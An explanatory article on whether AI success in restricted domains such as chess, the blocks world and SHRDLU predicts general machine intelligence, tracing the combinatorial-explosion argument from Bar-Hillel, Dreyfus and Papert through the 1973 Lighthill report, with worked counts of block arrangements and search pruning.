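# Does success in a restricted domain predict general machine intelligence? The argument from combinatorial growth

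## What the argument says and which quantities it says will grow

The argument from combinatorial growth is that a program's success in a restricted domain is a misleading sign of progress toward general machine intelligence, because the difficulty of the problem grows explosively as the subject matter widens. A machine with general intelligence could cope with roughly any subject or task that people can. Throughout the history of artificial intelligence (AI), people have seen a program play good chess, stack toy blocks on command, or diagnose one family of diseases, and have expected more work of the same kind to lead to such a machine. Critics have answered with this argument since 1960, and some add that general machine intelligence is therefore out of reach.

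A program's domain of discourse is the set of objects, facts and questions that its builders made it to deal with. For a chess program, the set contains the pieces, the squares, the rules and the question of what to play next. A restricted domain is one that the builders deliberately keep small. Planning researchers have long favoured the blocks world, which consists of a table and some blocks to stack. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but they defend studying it because simple artificial domains yield theorems and clean experiments about why planning is hard. The critics can accept all of this and still object to predictions about wider domains that rest on success in the blocks world.

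The critics' central term is combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possible combinations as one adds elements. The mathematician James Lighthill, whose survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), blamed the field's disappointments on it. He wrote "universe of discourse" where others write "domain".

1. A program succeeds in a restricted domain.
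2. Widening the domain multiplies the combinations that the program must handle.
3. The effort of building or running the program, or the length of the program, grows with the number of combinations.
4. So the success does not carry over to a wide domain.

The stronger conclusion takes a further step:

5. General machine intelligence, which would need the widest domain of all, is infeasible.

Few people dispute premise 1 for the older programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence*, children of average intelligence with no chess expertise would easily beat it at a newly invented variant of the game. The same entry reprints a 1637 passage by Descartes that anticipates the whole argument. Descartes wrote that a machine's organs need "some special adaptation for every particular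 action", and concluded that no machine could hold enough of them to act in all the events of life as reason lets people act.

The commentary site Mind Matters (2025) extends premise 1 to OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5. It credits their successes, too, to narrowing the problem, because such models turn everything into tokens (fragments of text) and run one fixed procedure over them: "However wide the surface domain is, the machinery is fixed." This is a different sense of narrowness from the chess program's, and it is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If the same machinery serves a domain that keeps widening, at least one part of the program has not grown with the combinations. The model may still have learned many more numbers in training, so a claim about growth needs to specify which quantity is being measured.

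Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. Someone can accept that a chess program's success is no evidence that it would succeed in medicine, and still expect some other design to handle both. To conclude that general intelligence is infeasible, the argument also needs two premises: that every design meets the same growth, and that the computation required at the scale of the human world exceeds anything people could carry out. The second premise depends on the number of elements as well as the rate of growth. A computation that takes one second at the start and doubles with each added element takes about twelve days after twenty additions and nearly 35,000 years after forty.

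In *A.I. Gone Awry*, the computer scientist Peter Kassan estimates how long a program for general intelligence would be. He allots one line of code to each connection between nerve cells in the human cortex and arrives at a program about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which he takes to have 40 million lines. Since larger software projects fail more often, he puts the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero. That estimate relies on the record of teams who write code by hand. Kassan allows that the program itself might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he calls the distinction unimportant. It is important if a machine can fill in the data. Other authors reach step 5 through theory. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* reports their view that the idea of general AI rests on fundamental mathematical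 impossibilities.

### Five quantities

Premise 3 is where most of the trouble lies, because writers on both sides have meant at least five things by what "grows".

- The number of possible situations, meaning the distinct states that the domain allows.
- The time spent searching. A program's search space consists of all the states or sequences of steps that it might have to examine, and the search time depends on how much of that space it does examine.
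- Program length, the number of bits it takes to write the program down. This includes the knowledge base (the stored facts and rules that the program draws on) and any learned numbers that it needs to run.
- The human labour or the training data that it takes to produce the program.
- The number of candidate programs that a designer would have to search through, if the designer had no better method than trying them. There are 2<sup>L</sup> strings of L bits, so each extra bit of length doubles this number.

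The size of a search space and the number of positions a program examines can differ by enormous factors. For a chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, the search space is the tree of possible continuations. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes a way to prune this tree. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it also tries the most promising moves early, it examines only about the square root of the full number of final positions, for example a million instead of a trillion, although the game still has as many positions as before. The guess about which moves look promising is a heuristic, a rule that reduces search by guessing where to look, usually without a guarantee of success.

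Even with pruning, the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with depth. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a search d turns deep has 30<sup>d</sup> final positions, and the pruned search examines roughly the square root of that number, 30<sup>d/2</sup>. The program can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same work, but searching beyond that depth again requires exponentially more work.

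A program's length also need not reflect the work that went into it. The pruning rule takes only a few lines of code, but by McCarthy's account he found it in 1956 mixed with another idea, and two colleagues at MIT didn't get it clear until about 1960. A program that contains a table of ten million random numbers is very long, but anyone with a random-number generator can produce it in a moment.

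### Toy blocks

The blocks world is a simple example in which the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly while other quantities barely grow. If the blocks are labelled, towers can be any height, and a tower's position on the table does not matter, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: six with all three in one tower, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and one with each block directly on the table.

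To count the arrangements of any number of blocks n, we first put the blocks in a row, which can be done in n! ways (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). We then cut the row into k towers by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 places to cut. We divide by k!, because the order of the towers on the table makes no difference, and add up the results for every k from 1 to n. With five blocks, there are 120 arrangements with one tower, 240 with two, 120 with three, 20 with four and 1 with five, for a total of 501.

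Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways, according to a table in Helmert's (2024) Basel course, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. Doubling the number of blocks from five to ten therefore multiplies the arrangements by nearly 118,000. A task in this world pairs a starting arrangement with a goal arrangement, and ten blocks allow about 3.5 quadrillion such pairs.

One short program handles them all. It moves the top block of any tower to the table until no block rests on another, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that this takes at most two moves per block and that planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. For ten blocks the exact limit is 18 moves, nine down and nine up, because at least one block already stands on the table at the start and at least one can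 stay there as the base of a goal tower. For eighteen blocks, which have some 589 quadrillion arrangements, the limit is 34.

Of the five quantities, then, only the number of situations has exploded. The plan takes a little longer to compute with each added block. The program's text stays the same, its author has no more work to do, and the number of candidate programs of that length does not change either. The program can ignore nearly everything about an arrangement: to decide on its next move it needs to know which blocks have nothing on top of them and what should go where in the goal. (Finding the shortest plan is a different and much harder problem.)

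This result has two limits. First, the method depends on a table with room for every block. Gupta and Nau show that if the table is small, the blocks differ in size and no block may rest on a smaller one, some tasks require an exponential number of moves. A seemingly modest change to the domain can therefore greatly increase the work, whatever program is used. Second, adding an eleventh block only adds another object of the same kind, whereas the critics mostly have in mind adding new kinds of things, such as string, glue, a cat and a child who owns the red block. The blocks example still refutes the general step from "there are too many situations" to "the program must be too long or too slow".

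### When the rules multiply

Suppose a program must rate how urgent a patient's case is from thirty yes/no features, such as fever, rash and recent travel. The features allow 2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824 situations. The number of rules the program needs depends on how the features combine.

If each feature adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, thirty rules are enough. If pairs interact, so that a fever counts for more after recent travel, the program needs up to one further rule for each pair. There are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so the total is at most 465. Interactions among three features at a time could add as many as 4,060 more. If all thirty interact arbitrarily, so that the right scores for a billion cases don't help predict the next one, the program needs a rule for every situation. Program length then explodes, and so does the labour or data needed to fill in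 the rules. Claude Shannon's counting argument of 1949 implies that, even for yes-or-no answers, nearly all the possible ways of assigning answers to situations are of this kind or close to it.

When the features act separately, a designer can find the right program without searching through a huge number of candidates. If each of the thirty amounts takes 8 bits to write down, there are 2<sup>240</sup> possible sets of amounts, a number with 73 digits. But if the score starts from zero, the designer can read all thirty amounts directly from thirty cases, each with a different feature present on its own. This works only if the designer knows, or guesses correctly, that the features act separately.

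Here is how the numbers grow with the number of features.

| Features | Rules if each acts separately | Further rules if pairs interact | Possible situations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

The number of rules for separate features grows linearly, so ten more features always require ten more rules. The number of rules for pairs roughly follows a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a constant factor multiplies the other by a constant factor. Doubling the features from 10 to 20, or from 20 to 40, multiplies the number of pairs by a little over four. The number of situations grows exponentially, which means by a constant factor for each unit added, and each new feature doubles it. The number of block arrangements grows even faster because the factor itself rises.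 The fifth block multiplies the count by about 7 and the tenth by about 13.

Power-law growth can also be steep. If the resources required rise with the tenth power of a domain's size, a domain ten times as large requires ten billion times the resources. "Exponential" has a definite meaning only when the unit is named. People who say that building an intelligent machine is exponentially hard rarely specify whether they mean per feature, per fact or per topic, and without a unit, their claim gives no curve to compare with the record.

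Kassan's case against neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted in training) confuses two of the quantities, the number of possible inputs and the work needed to test a system. He observes that a grid of eight by eight black-or-white cells can take 2<sup>64</sup> forms, more than 18 quintillion, and infers that nobody could ever test a network that has such a grid as its input. But a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers accepts exactly as many inputs, and engineers trust it without trying them all, because the design repeats one small step for each digit and they can check that step. Kassan's worry is more justified for a trained network, which has no such step to check, but it comes from not knowing how the network works, and the number of inputs adds little to it.

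The medical example leaves out the fact that somebody had to choose the thirty features. This kind of choice is central to McCarthy's notes to the mathematician Jacob Schwartz. He calls it an error to presume that combinatorial explosion is the main limit on AI programs. In his view, the programs of the time were too limited rather than too slow, because their builders had given them too few concepts to express common sense or even the specialised knowledge that the work required. If he is right, step 4 can hold for a program while premise 3 fails. The program would break down outside its domain because it could not represent what it encountered there, and searching the old combinations faster would not help.

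## Programs for small worlds and the first warnings, 1956 to 1972

In the late 1950s, researchers had only a few years of programs to judge by, and most of the results were encouraging. By 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, had proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played respectably, and an improved version later beat a former champion of Connecticut.

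Simon drew the inference that critics later attacked. In a 1957 talk, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He said their abilities would increase rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

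A year later Newell, Shaw and Simon explained their reasoning. Based on their experience with logic and chess, they wrote, "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Their chess program still had bugs, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

The extrapolation looked reasonable to Newell and Simon because their methods did not seem specific to logic or chess. Their General Problem Solver (GPS), running by 1959, was an attempt at one method for all problems. It compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't yet carry out the operation, it makes the missing condition a new goal and starts again. Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance,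 which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery and a repair shop has batteries, so the father must first contact the shop.

GPS used the same method for every problem, but somebody had to supply the states, the operations and the table for each one. It solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries wherever missionaries are present. The puzzle has 32 situations, of which 20 are safe, and the shortest solution takes 11 crossings. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had got GPS to work on eleven kinds of task. The core of the program had not grown, and the labour had grown slowly, by roughly one description per task. But most of these tasks were puzzles about as small as the river crossing, so they provided little evidence about search time in a wider domain.

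### The box in the pen

The first detailed warning came from machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had organised the field's first international conference, at MIT in 1952. In 1960 he published a survey with an appendix meant to show that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His example is a few lines from a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

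An English "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages have separate words for the two, so a translator of "the box was in the pen" must choose. Grammar does not help, because both senses are nouns. The neighbouring words help little more, since "the pen was in the box" uses the same words but normally refers to the writing instrument. Bar-Hillel argued that readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, fountain pens and playpens are. A dictionary does not contain this knowledge. To choose correctly in general, a machine would need something like a universal encyclopaedia. Bar-Hillel thought that idea fanciful, because the number of facts people know is in a certain sense infinite.

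Margaret Masterman, who directed the Cambridge Language Research Unit, gave a reply that she herself considered superficial. She objected that Bar-Hillel had made a trick sentence by transposing a common one, and had forgotten that a machine's thesaurus could have an entry for "in" (Masterman 1959). Such an entry might group "in" with words for enclosures and so favour the enclosure sense of "pen". But "the refill was in the pen" uses the same "in" and requires the writing-instrument sense, so the entry cannot decide both sentences.

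The claim that people know infinitely many facts is the weaker part of Bar-Hillel's argument. His example was that anyone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. He acknowledged that nobody stores all these facts; people infer them when they need them. A program can do the same with one stored number and a rule for comparing numbers, so it does not have to get longer to produce more facts.

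He also complained, with better reason, that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances. The difficulty is the time the search takes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, had little sympathy for the critics, but they reported the same trouble in programs that prove theorems from a store of facts. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that such a program does a presentable job when the problem is simple and the store is restricted. As its users relax the restrictions, "it grinds to an exponential stop of one sort or another".

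### The first step fallacy

Bar-Hillel raised a separate objection to a program that McCarthy proposed in 1958. The program would reason from everyday facts, and McCarthy sketched how it might work out that a man at his desk who wants to be at the airport should walk to his car and drive. Bar-Hillel replied in the discussion that a sound version of this deduction would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. He was not persuaded that anyone had taken even the first step.

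Bar-Hillel described a similar pattern in machine translation in his 1960 survey, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. During the first year, workers solved a large number of problems, and many of them came to feel that a working system was very near. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel came to call this kind of mistake the fallacy of the first step. People see a machine do badly what no machine could do before, and they suppose that most of the work is done. He held that the distance from doing a thing badly to doing it well is usually much greater than the distance from not doing it at all to doing it badly.

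Dreyfus found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Three years passed without any such theorems. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary.

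Dreyfus went well beyond Bar-Hillel's warning. He took the difficulties in this record to suggest that intelligent activity falls into separate areas, that digital computers can manage only some of them, and that the boundary was near. In his view, progress in the other areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He compared the optimists to an alchemist who, when asked about the gold, points to his many beautifully coloured solutions.

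In 2012 Dreyfus returned to the subject and credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the first step fallacy. He argued that anyone who speaks of a first step has already assumed that there is a last one. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. Dreyfus added that there was no reason to think AI was possible, in which case talk of incremental progress toward it would make no sense.

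### How SHRDLU understood its blocks

Around 1970, after Dreyfus's first attack, Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, built SHRDLU, the best-known program for a small world. It held a typed conversation in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could rearrange the objects with a simulated hand. Minsky and Papert describe its workings at length.

The program stores its facts as short statements, such as "one block supports another" or "a certain pyramid is blue". A parser, whose grammar Winograd wrote as a set of small programs, divides a sentence into groups of words. Other routines turn each group into a procedure. For example, "a red cube which supports a pyramid" becomes an instruction to find an object that is a block, has equal sides, is red, and has a pyramid on it. A theorem prover then runs this procedure against the stored facts.

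These parts can call on one another in the middle of a sentence, so the program can use facts to resolve ambiguities that grammar leaves open. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the pyramid that is already on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid on top of the block that is already in the box. In the recorded conversation, SHRDLU used its knowledge of its world to rule out the first reading, which did not fit the scene, and took the second. Bar-Hillel's translator had to make a choice of this general kind.

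SHRDLU carried out commands by breaking them into subgoals. If the user asked for one block while the hand was holding another, the theorem prover planned to put down the held block, looked for a big enough free space, and then planned to clear away whatever stood on the requested block. It planned the whole sequence before the hand moved. The program also kept a record of the larger goals. When the user asked why it had moved a block, and kept asking why, SHRDLU traced the chain of goals back to the user's own request.

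Much of this depends on the table being small. SHRDLU treats its information about positions as complete, so when the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it could answer that there had been only four. In most wider domains, a program cannot assume that a statement is false because it is missing from its store. The physics is also simplified. Objects never rotate, and each one rests on exactly one thing, so the program cannot represent the support of even a plain bridge across two blocks. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no example on the table and replied that it didn't know. The user could tell it who owned what, but Minsky and Papert call such facts token examples.

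The searches were easy for the same reason. At worst, a program may have to try a description that relates three things on every combination of three objects. Ten objects give 1,000 combinations if repeats count, and ten thousand objects, perhaps the contents of a house, give a trillion. For a fixed description, the number of combinations grows as a power of the number of objects, and each further thing the description mentions raises the exponent by one. A program can avoid most of the work by testing conditions in a good order. Minsky and Papert remark that the order hardly matters in the robot's tiny world. But to find a man in this room, it is better to look around the room than to go through all the men in the world. SHRDLU could rank conditions in this way, but its domain never tested this ability hard.

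Minsky and Papert also advised reading the conversation with some scepticism, because the vocabulary was small and the user stayed within what the program could handle. Winograd was blunter in a 1991 interview with the Charles Babbage Institute. He recalled that he had worked through the dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably answer a question close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people for moving blocks around. By 1986, in a book with Fernando Flores, he had given up the belief that this work would lead to machines that understand language. Lighthill's 1973 report also treated SHRDLU's success as tied to its small universe of discourse.

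### The case for starting small

Minsky and Papert knew that their programs were narrow. A young child can do many things, they wrote, whereas each program did only one kind of thing and usually needed major redesign before it could do another. They defended this approach by arguing that, early in a science, people make most progress when they study a few particular problems very thoroughly, because that is how they discover the phenomena and the difficulties. They expected ideas from their work on blocks to be useful elsewhere, but did not claim that a program for blocks would simply grow into a general one.

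Some researchers hoped to overcome exponential growth with more computing power or better general-purpose search. Minsky and Papert hoped instead for better ways to organise particular knowledge, including knowledge about when other knowledge is worth using. Their example was Patrick Winston's program, which learned to recognise structures made of blocks. From four scenes, two of which its teacher labelled as not being arches, it learned that an arch is a prism-shaped block resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. Minsky and Papert say that before learning this, the program would have described a scene of nine blocks by "an impossibly complex and almost useless network of relations". Nine blocks form 36 pairs. If the blocks make up three arches, there are only 12 pairs to consider, three inside each arch and three pairs of arches. A suitable concept therefore makes the description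 grow more slowly than the number of combinations, at least when the scene contains something the concept fits.

Minsky and Papert's best argument for small worlds comes from physics. An engineer analysing a real structure first assumes that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. An experienced engineer recognises this as a sign of an interesting resonance near that frequency and studies it with a slightly less simple model. Almost everything in the first model is false of the real structure, but the engineer has learned from it where to look. Minsky and Papert planned to build a collection of such "micro-worlds" and learn how to connect them, so that no single one would have to be extended to cover everything.

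In 1972, combining the micro-worlds was still a plan. They warned that a builder could handle each difficulty in a conversation with a special trick, but that as the special cases began to interact, the system would become unwieldy and finally incomprehensible. The same problem appears in the patient-rating example, where rules for pairs and triples of features are added to the rules for single features. Knowledge about when to use each micro-world was supposed to prevent this, but they had no working system in which it did.

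### Papert's answer to Dreyfus

Papert had already replied to Dreyfus in a long and often abusive memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His main complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, but not which computers or how well. He had also written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. On the natural reading of that sentence, Dreyfus underestimated a combinatorial explosion. With an average of seven legal moves per position, which Papert considered plausible, twenty moves give 7<sup>20</sup> sequences, about 80 quadrillion, and a machine that examined a million of them per second would need some 2,500 years.

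Dreyfus also argued that the facts that might matter are unlimited. Someone betting on a horse may have to consider its allergy to goldenrod, or the jockey's quarrel with the owner that morning, and no list of such factors is ever complete. He concluded that a machine that leaves some of them out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert agreed, but pointed out that people also leave factors out and sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. The argument therefore rules out an infallible machine, but not one with ordinary human intelligence, which is also fallible.

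A chess game also helped Papert's case against Dreyfus. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Not long afterwards, Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won.

In a section called "The Size of Intelligence", Papert explains why small programs disappoint. Under one theory, intelligence comes from some special property of the brain, which a machine either has or lacks. Under another, which he favours, intelligence emerges from knowledge and from operations on knowledge. To see a room, for example, a machine needs to know about light, shadows, perspective and the stability of objects. He says the list is finite but perhaps longer than one programmer could manage with one IBM 7094, a large computer of the day. If this theory is right, a little intelligence "is not intelligence at all but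 stupidity", and a truly intelligent system has to be big.

Papert then sorted the possible obstacles into four kinds: things no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. Dreyfus saw an obstacle of the first kind. Papert thought that money and people mattered most, since every experiment Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming effort than a new programming language. He concluded that their failures showed very little about what a large system could do. This is a fair answer to Dreyfus, but it also weakens the optimists' case. If small programs are too small for their failures to matter, their successes also show very little, and they support neither Simon's moderate extrapolation nor the boundary Dreyfus drew.

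### How many facts

In his introduction to the 1968 collection *Semantic Information Processing*, Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He based this on the kinds of thing that people with common sense know, such as the uses and properties of a few thousand objects, hundreds of facts about hundreds of people, thousands of facts about tens of people, and tens of facts about thousands of people. Each of the three groups of facts about people comes to ten thousand or somewhat more. He suggested that readers who were not convinced multiply his figures by ten.

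Minsky reached this figure by adding up categories, which assumes that the knowledge base grows in proportion to the number of subjects it covers. Meeting someone new, for example, adds some facts without changing the old ones. Four years later, Minsky and Papert expected growth to eventually become slower still. They wrote that the common sense needed to get to the airport or change a tyre would fill a small book, and that each new problem area would fill a new catalogue. Eventually a system would know so much that many new problems would require only a few additional pieces of knowledge, but they did not think this could be expected until the system had the breadth of knowledge of a child finishing elementary school. They were describing linear growth that later slows, rather than a combinatorial explosion, but they had no measurements for either stage. The Cyc project later tested the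 idea.

Storage, at least, was a manageable problem. If each fact takes 1,000 bits, a million facts take a billion bits. Papert gave a memory of that size as an example of something too expensive to have in 1968. The IBM 7094 held about 1.2 million bits, roughly 1/850 of the amount needed. An ordinary phone now holds about a trillion.

The words "properly organised" matter more than the number of facts. A hundred thousand facts form about five billion pairs, and a program that had to consider them pair by pair would again be stopped by exponential growth as soon as it chained a few steps together. Dreyfus had objected that a digital computer takes too long to search enormous lists. Papert replied that nobody finds a telephone number by reading the directory from the beginning. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 20 comparisons, compared with an average of half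 a million in an unordered list.

This answers the objection as Dreyfus put it, but a directory works because the caller already has a name to look up. The reader of Bar-Hillel's story has no heading to look up for the relative sizes of toy boxes and fountain pens, and must first notice that size is relevant. Papert concedes a similar point elsewhere in the memo, where he says that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the entries in a long list that most resemble a given one.

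### What the fallacy proves

The first step fallacy is a real fallacy. Suppose someone gives a method a 10 percent chance of extending to general intelligence. If it does extend, it might have a 95 percent chance of succeeding with toy blocks. If it doesn't, it may still have a 90 percent chance, because its designers chose the blocks to suit it. Success with the blocks then raises the chance that the method extends from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent. Simon's forecast needed much stronger evidence, but he had no success that a method that doesn't extend would have been unlikely to achieve.

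But the same arithmetic does not support the conclusion that general machine intelligence is impossible. In this example the success still raises the probability slightly, and even an uninformative success could not lower it. Papert countered Dreyfus's comparison with a hill by citing the Wright brothers' twelve-second flight at Kitty Hawk. Both comparisons persuade because we already know the outcome, that no hill reaches the sky and that aeroplanes went on to fly much further, so neither helps someone who does not yet know which case applies. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger put the choice fairly in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), writing that one could take the slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers or as normal when overcoming enormous difficulties.

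A bad forecast doesn't prove impossibility, so Dreyfus also needed his separate claim that intelligence is discontinuous and that digital computers stop at a boundary. In chess, one of his examples, that boundary moved within two years of his survey. Simon had badly underestimated how long a computer would need to become chess champion. His ten-year forecast ran out in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. That win also showed that Dreyfus had been wrong about where computers would stop.

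## The Lighthill report of 1973 and the replies to it

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted a view from outside the field. In September 1971 he wrote to Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work in fluid dynamics. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, reports from the archives that Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, and argues that the council gave him a preliminary steer, although the inquiry looked independent. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with comments from four other scientists.

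Lighthill sorts AI research into three categories in his report. Category A is advanced automation, such as reading print or translating documents. Category C is the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", is meant to connect the other two, and he counts chess programs and SHRDLU as robots. He finds respectable if disappointing progress in A and C and thinks that B has failed. Most programs for toy worlds belong to B, so his argument against B is also an argument against inferring much from success in small domains.

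### What Lighthill meant by the explosion

Lighthill wrote that, as a mathematician, he was inclined to single out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of 25 years of disappointment. He defined the explosion as an obstacle to building "a self-organising system on a large knowledge base", which arises because the number of possible ways of grouping the elements of the knowledge base "according to particular rules" grows explosively as the base gets larger.

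How fast the number of groupings grows depends on the rules. If the rules only combine facts in twos or threes, the number grows roughly as a power of the number of facts, as with the interacting features in the patient-rating example. If any selection of facts might matter, a hundred facts allow about 10<sup>30</sup> selections, and each further fact doubles that number. Lighthill did not say which kind of grouping he had in mind.

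The word "self-organising" also limits the definition. A self-organising program has to determine which facts belong together. If its builders supply this information, it can skip most of the possible groupings. This fits Lighthill's finding that problem-solving programs for chessboards and table tops were effective "when and only when" the programmers had put in a substantial quantity of human knowledge about the domain.

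Lighthill's main example of success was DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of a chemical compound mostly from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the compound's fragments. Its builders had studied in great detail how structures relate to spectra. Chess programs relied on an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by weighing many measurable features. People had chosen the features and weights, so Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the computer only with speed and reliability. General problem-solving programs had always been disappointing on actual problems.

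Lighthill's argument is roughly as follows. A general method without special knowledge has to search through too many combinations. Knowledge of the domain removes most of the search, but people have to supply it for each domain. A wider domain needs a larger knowledge base, whose elements can combine in many more ways. The knowledge added to limit the search therefore leads to another combinatorial explosion when the domain is large.

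Lighthill came closest to saying this in a postscript on SHRDLU, Winograd's program that conversed about toy blocks. Some researchers had told him that Winograd's thesis revived their optimism, and he praised it warmly. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. The material was so limited that the program could resolve ambiguous sentences by ordinary theorem proving. Extending these methods to a much wider range of subjects, he wrote, "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

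This conclusion depends on whether the program has to consider groupings across its whole knowledge base. Suppose it knows a hundred subjects, with 1,000 facts in each. All 100,000 facts form about five billion pairs, but the facts in one subject form only 499,500. If the program can tell which subject a question belongs to, adding another subject doesn't lengthen the search within the others. It still has to identify the subject, and some questions may involve several. Minsky and Papert's plan for connected micro-worlds relied on this kind of division. Nobody had built such a system, so Lighthill had reason to doubt that anyone could do so soon, but he gave no argument that it must fail.

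In Lighthill's definition, the number of groupings explodes as the knowledge base grows. His survey does not derive this explosion or give a growth rate, and he did not claim that program length grows exponentially. Some later summaries say he claimed that a wide domain requires more knowledge than people could enter by hand. That claim about human labour goes beyond his wording, which concerns the difficulty of structuring and searching a large knowledge base. He also declined to speculate about anything after the year 2000, so he did not go on to say that general machine intelligence is infeasible.

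### Two ways for the search to grow

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B. If a program has n alternatives at each step and a solution takes r steps, Sutherland explained, there are n<sup>r</sup> possible paths. He wrote that researchers had known this for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if computers could be intelligent just by running huge random searches, which heuristics were meant to avoid.

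Lighthill had objected that people supply the heuristics, which he called a serious setback to the more extreme versions of the AI philosophy. Sutherland thought this beside the point, because working out how to state and use such knowledge was one of the aims of the research. He considered Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with very large knowledge bases almost an act of faith. He was right that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, but this also left the optimists without evidence for wide domains. Sutherland conceded that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics.

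His formula, n<sup>r</sup>, gives the number of paths when there are n alternatives at each of r steps, and it can grow in two ways. If solutions still take eight steps but the alternatives at each step double from 30 to 60, the number of paths rises 256-fold, following a steep power law in n. If there are still 30 alternatives but solutions get longer, every extra step multiplies the paths by 30, and the growth is exponential. A broader domain might mean more alternatives, longer solutions, or both, but someone who learns about a new subject does not necessarily have to solve problems that take more steps.

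### What pruning does to the growth

A good search method can greatly reduce the work of playing chess. If each position offers 30 moves and a program looks eight moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, there are 30<sup>8</sup>, or about 656 billion, lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning, the method from McCarthy's notes, reduces this to 1,619,999, about twice 30<sup>4</sup>, if the program tries the best moves first. A machine that examines a million positions a second would need over a week for the full search and under two seconds for the pruned one.

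| Moves ahead | All lines of play | Roughly, with well-ordered pruning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 810,000 | 900 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 810,000 |
| 12 | 531 quadrillion | 729 million |
| 16 | 430 sextillion | 656 billion |

The growth is still exponential with pruning. Lighthill wrote of theorem proving that the explosion rapidly cancels out any advantage from more computer power. In this example, a thousandfold increase in speed lets the full search look about two moves further ahead and the pruned search about four. The gain is small compared with the increase in speed, but four more moves can be worth a lot in chess.

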